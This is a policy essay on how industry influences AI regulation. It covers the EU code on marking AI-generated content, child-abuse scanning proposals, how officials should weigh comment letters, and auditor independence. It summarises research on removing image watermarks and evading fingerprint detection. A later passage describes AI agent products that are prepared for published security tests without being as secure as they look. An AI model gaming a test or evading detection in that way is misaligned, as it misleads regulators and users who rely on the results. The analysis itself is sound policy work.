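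The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) with its final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of marks | Several layers | Two layers for most formats, or an alternative that performs at least as well |
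| Signed record | Origin of the content and type of operation | Whether AI made or altered the content; further details optional |
| Logs or digital fingerprints of output | Required where the marks fall short | Optional |
| Plain text | Watermark, plus a signed certificate for users who want one | Watermark only, with an exception for very short text |
| Marks built into AI models | Required of companies that supply models to others | Encouraged |

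Most of these changes gave developers more freedom. CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage* fits this pattern. It reports that companies complained about burdens and overly prescriptive rules, while civil society groups wanted stronger safeguards. Small developers also warned that large platforms could more easily absorb the cost of complex marking systems. But the experts had described their first draft as high-level and expected to change it, so some of the changes might have happened without the complaints.

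Companies lost some arguments. Some participants said that marking content in several layers was infeasible. The human rights group WITNESS rejected this argument in *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026), and the final code kept two layers. WITNESS (2026) also objected that the second draft's clause on signed records, unlike the clauses on other marks, did not mention privacy. Under the final clause, developers are to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the optional details. WITNESS's objection may have led to this change, though others could have raised the same point.

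The code does not name C2PA, but the IPTC (2026), a news-industry standards body that uses C2PA itself, says that no other technology meets the clause on signed records. Deep Media, which sells deepfake detection, published a table matching its C2PA product to the code's clauses. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), companies that sell marking and detection tools can also sign the code.

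Signing gives a developer a benefit similar to a presumption of conformity, although the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign may have to compare its own method with the code point by point and answer more questions from regulators. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026).

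The clause on alternatives is the code's main protection against lock-in. It lets developers use other methods, or even a single method, if they prove to regulators that the result is at least as effective, robust, reliable and interoperable. There are no agreed common tests for this yet, so developers rely on their own documented tests, which regulators can review. Developers can still use alternatives this way, but the cost is hard to predict, so many companies will probably just use two layers.

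One jurisdiction's choice can also spread. According to the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who led the work on marking said that California's Act had played "an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the European rules. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun watermarking output everywhere, not only in Europe. A single system is cheaper for the company and helps more people identify AI content, but it makes changing methods later more expensive. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's guide, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

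#### Whether the marks survive

Tests suggest that legislators were right not to name a particular watermark. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures and had an AI model reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made with one fairly resilient method, while older attacks removed at most 3%. Watermarks that change what a picture shows, instead of only its pixels, held up better. If a law had required a pixel-only watermark, developers would have had to keep using it after an effective attack became public.

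Signed records have a different weakness, which is that they are of little use if platforms discard or ignore them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. The format did not fail technically, but only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real. California's duty on platforms addresses this problem directly, which is an argument for requiring a common format despite the risk of lock-in.

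The European code requires marks to withstand cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks, as far as is technically feasible. It sets no minimum detection rate, so a developer could report testing for all of these and still have a watermark that often disappears. A numerical minimum would be easier to enforce, but if the experts had set it too high, only one or two companies' methods might have passed, much as only SawStop could readily meet the table-saw test.

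### Detecting child sexual abuse material

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting courts or independent authorities order online services to detect known images of child sexual abuse, new images, or attempts by adults to groom children. Services can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that stay nearly the same when somebody resizes a picture. To find new images or grooming, they need AI classifiers, which estimate whether something is abusive.

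The proposal left the choice of product open but largely settled the general approach. Article 10 was written as a performance standard. Services did not have to use any specific technology, but their tools had to be effective, sufficiently reliable and as unintrusive as possible. A new EU Centre would offer some tools free of charge. However, a service that received an order would have had to scan automatically, and services with end-to-end encryption cannot read users' messages in transit. They would probably have had to scan on people's phones before encryption, a method that many security researchers consider unsafe.

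Thorn, an American charity, campaigned for the proposal and sells Safer, software that detects abusive images with fingerprints and classifiers. In September 2023 the news site Balkan Insight published a letter in which Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, thanked Thorn for helping to provide evidence for it. Johansson rejected the suggestion that Thorn had undue influence. Thorn says in its defence that it has no shareholders and that income from Safer supports its work for children.

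That fairly answers the charge of profiteering. But a charity can still depend on income from a product, and officials need independent evidence of how well the product works, whatever its maker's motives. The Commission's impact assessment repeated Thorn's figure that its classifier could reach 99.9% precision (999 of every 1,000 flagged images were abusive) while finding 80% of the abusive images in a test set.

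Precision depends heavily on how common abusive images are in the test. If they made up half of the test set, these figures would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08% of innocent images. If a million images on a messaging service included ten abusive ones, the same classifier would find eight of them and also flag about 800 innocent images, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. These proportions are invented, but they show that a vendor's test result can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how its software would perform under the rule.

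Fingerprinting produces fewer errors of this kind, but people can evade it. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Crețu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye altered more than 99.9% of test images enough to escape detection while keeping their content recognisable. The software can still catch the many offenders who will not go to this trouble. But a law that requires scanning gives determined offenders a stable system to study, and services that have built scanning into their apps would find it expensive to remove.

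In November 2023 the European Parliament supported a narrower version that would limit orders to suspected people or groups and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. EU governments did not agree on a position until November 2025, when they dropped compulsory detection and kept scanning voluntary. Under their version, Thorn could still sell Safer to services that chose to scan, but it would not gain the much larger market that detection orders might have created. Privacy campaigners, security researchers and several governments had opposed the orders, and criticism of Thorn was only a small part of the dispute.

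### When a fixed method is worth having

A fixed method is most valuable when people benefit from using the same one. Suppose 20 developers mark their pictures in 20 different formats and 50 platforms want to read them all. That would require building and maintaining 1,000 connections. With a common format, each developer and each platform adapts its software once, for a total of 70 adaptations. A somewhat better format might not justify giving up the common one, which is the point Liebowitz and Margolis make about switching costs.

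Officials can also be justified in requiring a mediocre method because it is easy to check. New York City's median metric misses some unfair pass marks, but a journalist can recalculate an employer's impact ratios from its published scoring rates. A more accurate metric would protect applicants less if the city had nobody who could check it. Sometimes officials need to specify only the test. The CPSC's probe would have made every saw easy to check while letting manufacturers decide how to stop the blade.

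Requiring a specific method is riskier when people are trying to defeat it. The fingers a saw brake must detect stay the same, but people look for ways to remove watermarks and disguise illegal images. A method that works when officials write the rule may fail a year later, and attackers can keep adapting while officials take comments on a revision.

The European code partly follows this approach to marking. Developers must follow established standards for signed records, which are useful only if everyone's software can read them. They can choose their own watermark, but by February 2, 2027 they must give others a way to find the right detector, such as a public signpost in the file. This lets developers replace a broken watermark without changing how people look for one.

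Even an open format gives somebody control over part of the system. C2PA keeps a list of the organisations whose certificates verification software should trust. If a small developer cannot get a certificate from one of them, people who check its pictures might see a warning that the source is unknown, even if the developer has followed the specification exactly.

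## Keeping industry expertise while limiting capture

Ignoring companies' comment letters would reduce their influence over rules, but it would probably make the rules worse. Companies often know better than officials whether a requirement is feasible, what it costs, where a technology fails and which sentences in a draft make no sense. HireVue found a loophole in New York City's definition of machine learning, and the US Chamber of Commerce told Colorado that it was unrealistic to send people instructions by post within 24 hours.

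### What officials want from a letter

Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne surveyed 115 former EPA regulators for a study published in 2024. Tran and colleagues report that these regulators valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Former officials may prefer to remember being persuaded by data rather than by a threat to sue, so the survey is better evidence of what they wanted than of what changed their minds. The EPA also employs many scientists, while a small consumer protection office writing an AI rule may want the same data but be less able to check it.

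Officials can check some kinds of industry help more easily than others. They can confirm a drafting error by rereading the draft, and they can reproduce a technical failure if the company explains how it happened. Claims about cost are harder to check because the company usually holds the only records.

Evidence can also be useless because the sender leaves out details. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology*, a 2026 guide for scientists, notes that systematic reviews often keep only about 5% of the papers they first identify. One review of the chemical diisobutyl phthalate started with 1,184 potentially relevant papers and used 19. Reviewers often exclude a study because its authors did not say that they assigned samples at random, even if they did. An AI company's test results have a similar weakness if its letter omits the model version,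 the number of test runs or how often the model failed.

### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They say that anyone who alleges it should show three things:

1. A definition of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
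3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Under their definition, the shift must also be consistent or repeated, so one favourable clause does not amount to capture. They write mainly about regulated industries but accept that other interests, which would include compliance vendors, can capture a rule.

The public interest is the hardest of these terms to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one possible measure is the aim of the statute the agency is carrying out. This works fairly well where the statute is specific, but less well where legislators left a gap, as they did in California's law on automated decisions, or where companies had already influenced the statute.

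A motive does not prove that a company acted on it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made very useful to the railroads. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, contains only a prediction by someone with a possible interest in the outcome.

Agreement between a letter and a rule does not prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A rule that requires outside audits earns money for auditors no matter who proposed it, so BABL AI's support for such a rule in New York did not show that the city had put auditors' interests first.

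Companies may also support a rule because they have already paid to comply with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust once they had met it. He presumed that they wanted to keep the rule because its cost would deter new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American policy could explain the rule's survival equally well.

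Colorado's definition of "materially influence" shows how hard it is to prove the industry's role. The interim draft arguably moved away from the statute, as the Chamber had asked, but the attorney general's office had already written the narrower test. Companies benefited from the clause and may have influenced it, but the evidence does not establish capture.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss real cases of capture. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator they consider perhaps the closest match, there is no clear proof that the industry caused the shift. Their standard suits a historian with access to archives better than a citizen with 30 days to object to a draft, but people can object to a bad clause without accusing anyone of capture.

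Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a rule would have brought the public a net benefit of $100 million a year. If lobbying reduces the benefit to $60 million, capture is weak, and repealing the rule would cost the public the remaining $60 million. If lobbying turns it into a net loss of $10 million, capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one.

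Most of the agencies the book's contributors examined fit the weaker description. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is neither absolute nor one-dimensional. Industry can also use its influence to weaken or remove a rule, which they call corrosive capture. Critics who demand repeal at every sign of influence may therefore give an industry what it wanted.

### When to believe a biased source

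Officials have to decide how far to trust a letter long before anyone could prove capture. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities*, a 2007 paper, acknowledges a growing literature showing that industry-funded studies favour their sponsors more often than other studies do. It also suggests that bias may attract funding as well as result from it, as when a company funds scientists who already agree with it. In either case, officials would lose information by discarding an industry-funded study.

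An invented example shows how much a biased letter can be worth. Suppose an agency thinks that a strict safety test for AI agents is equally likely to be feasible or infeasible. Its officials can update that estimate with a simple formula:

odds after the letter = odds before × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

Suppose a company that sells a test would call it feasible 95% of the time if it were feasible and 80% of the time if it were not. A letter from the company calling the test feasible would then multiply the odds that it is feasible by only 1.19. Suppose also that a developer that would have to pass the test would call it feasible 40% of the time if it were and 5% of the time if it were not. The same statement from the developer would multiply the odds by eight.

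| Claim | Chance of claim if test is feasible | Chance of claim if it is not | Probability of feasibility after the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller: feasible | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Seller: not feasible | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Developer: feasible | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Developer: not feasible | 60% | 95% | 39% |

Both companies are biased, but a letter from either is informative when it goes against the company's own interest. More often, the seller will call the test feasible and the developer will disagree. If they reached their views independently, the two letters lower the probability that the test is feasible from 50% to 43%, so the officials have learned little.

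More letters help only if they contain separate evidence. Letters from ten sellers who had each tested the product independently would raise the probability to 85%. If all ten had copied a trade association's letter, the probability would stay at about 54%.

Officials also need to check that an apparent admission goes against the company's interest. A large developer might call an expensive test feasible because its smaller competitors could not afford it. If the developer would call an infeasible test feasible 30% of the time, instead of 5%, its letter would raise the probability that the test is feasible only to 57%.

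Better evidence can make a seller's letter more useful. Suppose the agency asks sellers to publish their tests so that competitors can repeat them, and this cuts the rate of false claims from 80% to 10%. The seller's letter would then raise the probability to 90%. The seller would be just as biased, but competitors would be more likely to expose a false claim.

### Disclosure of products, funders and patents

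An agency could ask everyone who sends a substantial letter to name any product they sell that the proposed wording would favour, and anyone who paid for the letter or its evidence. The US Supreme Court similarly requires people who file briefs in cases to which they are not parties to say, in general, whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and who paid for it.

Disclosure would help officials estimate how likely a commenter would be to make the same claim if it were false. Tran and colleagues cite a study of tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest and on sources that were not peer-reviewed. An official who doesn't know who funded such a source might mistake it for independent research.

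Agencies would need to ask about patents separately, since California's air regulator did not know that Unocal was seeking a patent on the properties the company wanted regulated. A full patent search could be expensive for a large company, so an agency could limit the duty to disclose to patents and applications known to the people who prepared the letter. Companies that fail to disclose would also need to face a penalty, such as losing the right to charge royalties to anyone who follows the rule. Most agencies would probably need a new law to impose that penalty.

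AI rulemaking makes limited use of disclosure. Readers of the letters to NIST on AI agents have to find out for themselves what the senders sell, and consultants on Europe's AI standards committee do not have to name their clients publicly.

Disclosure is a small burden, but it may lead officials to discount vendors' claims too heavily. HireVue had an obvious interest in New York's rule, but its point about cross-validation was correct. Officials should check claims labeled as coming from a vendor rather than ignore them.

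### Paying for expertise on the other side

Carpenter and colleagues linked wealthy organisations' success to the expertise in their comment letters. They suggest giving poorer organisations legal help and subsidies to write technical comments. Small companies may need this help as much as advocacy groups do.

Carpenter and colleagues give the example of the Dodd-Frank Act's cap on debit-card fees. The law exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets, but small banks feared that the cap would become the normal price for everyone. Their association asked the Federal Reserve to make card networks set separate rates for exempt banks, and the Federal Reserve refused. Its officials had held several individual meetings with large banks, including Bank of America and JPMorgan, but none with a small bank. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the large banks' dominance is one possible explanation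 for the refusal. An AI start-up could similarly be exempt from a rule and still have to meet its terms because large customers demand it.

More signatures are a poor substitute for expertise. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) found no substantive EPA response to more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns, so a few weeks of an engineer's time may help an advocacy group more than another petition.

California's utilities regulator already pays groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, and utility customers bear the cost. Paying only for useful contributions discourages padding, but a group has to finance its work until the regulator decides. Paying in advance avoids this problem, but the government then has to choose which groups to fund, and a group that depends on the funding may hesitate to criticise the government.

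The EU funds trade union and consumer groups in advance to take part in standards work, including on AI. This funding will help only if expertise contributes to success, which Carpenter and colleagues could not prove.

### Coalitions with different interests

Groups with little money can also form coalitions. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar studied coalitions that commented on about 350 rules from about 90 federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar measured their influence by the wording their letters shared with the final rules.

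Dwidar told the podcast host Matt Grossmann that coalitions of different types of organisations had significantly more influence. An example would be a company such as Sony working with a civil liberties group such as the ACLU. Coalitions that crossed party lines, included businesses or had more resources did not have this advantage.

Carpenter and colleagues describe Dwidar's research differently. They say the influential coalitions include those with greater resources, so joining a coalition may not remove the advantage of money. Organisations may also form broad coalitions around requests that agencies would have accepted anyway. Businesses rarely joined coalitions in Dwidar's data, so there is less evidence about coalitions that include them.

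Joint letters still deserve to be taken seriously. If a developer and a civil rights group both call a clause workable, officials have less reason to suspect that self-interest explains the claim. This reasoning fails if the developer funds the civil rights group. A 2021 study by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that charities were more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after receiving its donation, and that their comments were more similar to the company's. A joint letter is therefore more credible if its signatories disclose any money that passed between them.

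Agencies could invite joint letters, but they would have to give organisations more time to agree on the text. These organisations may also settle their differences in ways that disadvantage people outside the coalition, such as the job applicants who hardly took part in New York's rulemaking.

### Rules that leave room for better methods

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that governments should rarely write technology-specific rules. Dickinson warns that such rules can lock in early designs, that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving field, and that large technology companies are likely to influence the rules in their own favour. In this view, general laws on fraud, contracts and harm can deal with most problems caused by AI.

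General laws leave companies free to change their methods, but they mostly work after something has gone wrong, and only if the victim finds out. Job applicants scored by software often don't find out. Courts can also come to accept an industry's own practices, as American judges did when they began to defer to employers' anti-discrimination procedures. Dickinson's warning is a stronger argument for careful wording than for having no rule.

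#### Performance standards and open tests

Performance standards leave room for better methods, as does the clause on alternatives in the EU's code on marking AI content. The main drawback is for small companies, which may prefer exact instructions to the expense of proving that their own method is good enough. A regulator can offer both flexibility and exact instructions by naming one method that is sufficient but optional, and by setting itself a deadline to decide on any alternative.

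The regulator then needs a test that no single vendor owns. An open conformance test is a published procedure that anyone can run to check whether a product meets a standard. It lets a new company challenge an established one and makes vendors' claims easier to verify.

A regulator could keep part of a test secret to stop developers from merely learning to pass it. Suppose the regulator has 1,000 attacks for testing AI agents and publishes 800 of them. If a product stops 99% of the published attacks but only 70% of the other 200, its developer has probably prepared for the test without making the product as secure as it looks. The regulator would have to replace the secret attacks regularly, which takes money and expertise.

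AI rules do not yet go this far. Outsiders cannot check the data behind a New York hiring audit, and the European code still relies on developers' own tests.

#### Royalty-free licences and review dates

If a rule would require a patented method, the regulator can ask for a free licence before adopting the rule, while it can still choose another method. The World Wide Web Consortium, whose accessibility guidelines Colorado cited, generally requires participants to license the patents needed for its standards free of charge. C2PA's specification for signed records is also royalty-free, although companies that already sell C2PA tools keep their head start over new suppliers. A company that has spent heavily on an invention may refuse such terms, and the regulator could then lose access to the best method. A low fixed royalty might keep the inventor involved, but everyone else would still have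 to pay it.

A review date forces officials to reconsider a method even if nobody asks them to. The EU's AI Office plans regular reviews of its code on AI content. Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby, and those that have paid for the old method may resist changing it.

Regulators could make reviews more useful by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a change. For example, they could promise to reconsider a watermark if independent testers removed it from more than 10% of images. An automatic expiry date would put more pressure on officials than a review date, but opponents could then end the rule by delaying its replacement.

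### Auditors' independence and liability

New York City's rule on hiring audits and California's new law on AI verifiers both require independence, but employers and suppliers in New York still choose and pay their auditors.

A regulator could assign auditors instead. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had been hiring their own pollution auditors. In a randomised trial published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions.

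The trial is unusually strong evidence, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to separate their effects. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also simpler than auditing an AI system. Random assignment would be difficult for the most advanced models, because few people are qualified to evaluate them.

Liability gives auditors another reason to be honest. Suppose an auditor finds serious bias in a client's software. The client pays $50,000 a year and would probably stay for another four years, so reporting the problem could cost the auditor $200,000. If the auditor hides it and has a 5% chance of having to pay $2 million in damages, the expected cost is only $100,000. If the regulator rechecks enough audits to raise that chance to 15%, the expected cost rises to $300,000, which is more than the auditor could lose by reporting the problem.

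Liability therefore works better alongside spot checks, which Eticas has also recommended for hiring audits. Liability would make audits more expensive, because auditors would need insurance, and it could drive out small non-profits. It would also do little to deter an auditor that could not afford the damages. New York's law places duties on employers, not auditors, so it gives the city little power over an auditor that does poor work.

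### Whether courts should enforce the duty to answer comments

All these safeguards assume that the comment process is worth keeping, which Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, doubts. In *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that court-enforced notice and comment adds years to making controversial rules and favours the companies that can afford to write detailed comments. He urges people who want effective regulation to reconsider their support for it.

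Pierce points to cases in which officials acted without these procedures or court review. Between 1852 and 1855, a federal commission issued safety rules that reduced steamboat explosions by more than 80%. In 2008 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury took emergency action against the financial crisis within months. These examples show that officials can sometimes act well and quickly without a comment process, but they don't show how often officials would do so.

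Pierce relies on studies by Wagner and colleagues and by Krawiec for evidence of bias. Both found a very large imbalance, but much of it arose before the agencies had published a draft, including all the meetings Krawiec counted. Ending the duty to answer comments would leave these meetings in place and could make them more important.

The duty also protects people with less power. Public interest groups can build a record for court too, and they challenged some of the EPA's air-pollution rules. Procedures that slow a new rule also slow the repeal of an old one, which matters to the people the old rule protects.

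In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules that six U.S. science agencies issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025, the first months of President Trump's second term. The agencies bypassed notice and comment for 182 of them, or about 30%. The count includes final rules that agencies issued without publishing a draft. Its publisher, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), is an advocacy group critical of the administration. Some of these rules may have been minor or lawfully exempt, so the figure does not show that agencies removed 182 important protections without public input.

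There is also evidence that comments can help groups other than companies. In *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, Judge-Lord (2022) compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 agencies between 1993 and 2020. When groups raised concerns about who bears a policy's costs and who benefits, agencies more often changed their final rules to address them. Agencies might have made some of the changes anyway, but the pattern counts against Pierce's claim that it is "completely fictional" to think the process gives beneficiaries an effective voice.

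American AI policy also gives reason to doubt that removing the duty would reduce companies' influence. The duty did not apply to the AI Action Plan, which still gave companies much of what they wanted. It also did not apply to the White House's later framework on AI security, which had no public docket.

Congress could reduce the burden that Pierce describes without abolishing agencies' duty to answer comments. It could let agencies require a short summary at the start of every long submission and oblige them to answer only the points listed there. Companies could still attach 200 pages of data, but officials would no longer have to search them for a hidden objection. Small organisations might leave out an important point, so the agency would need to let them correct a summary before the comment period closed.
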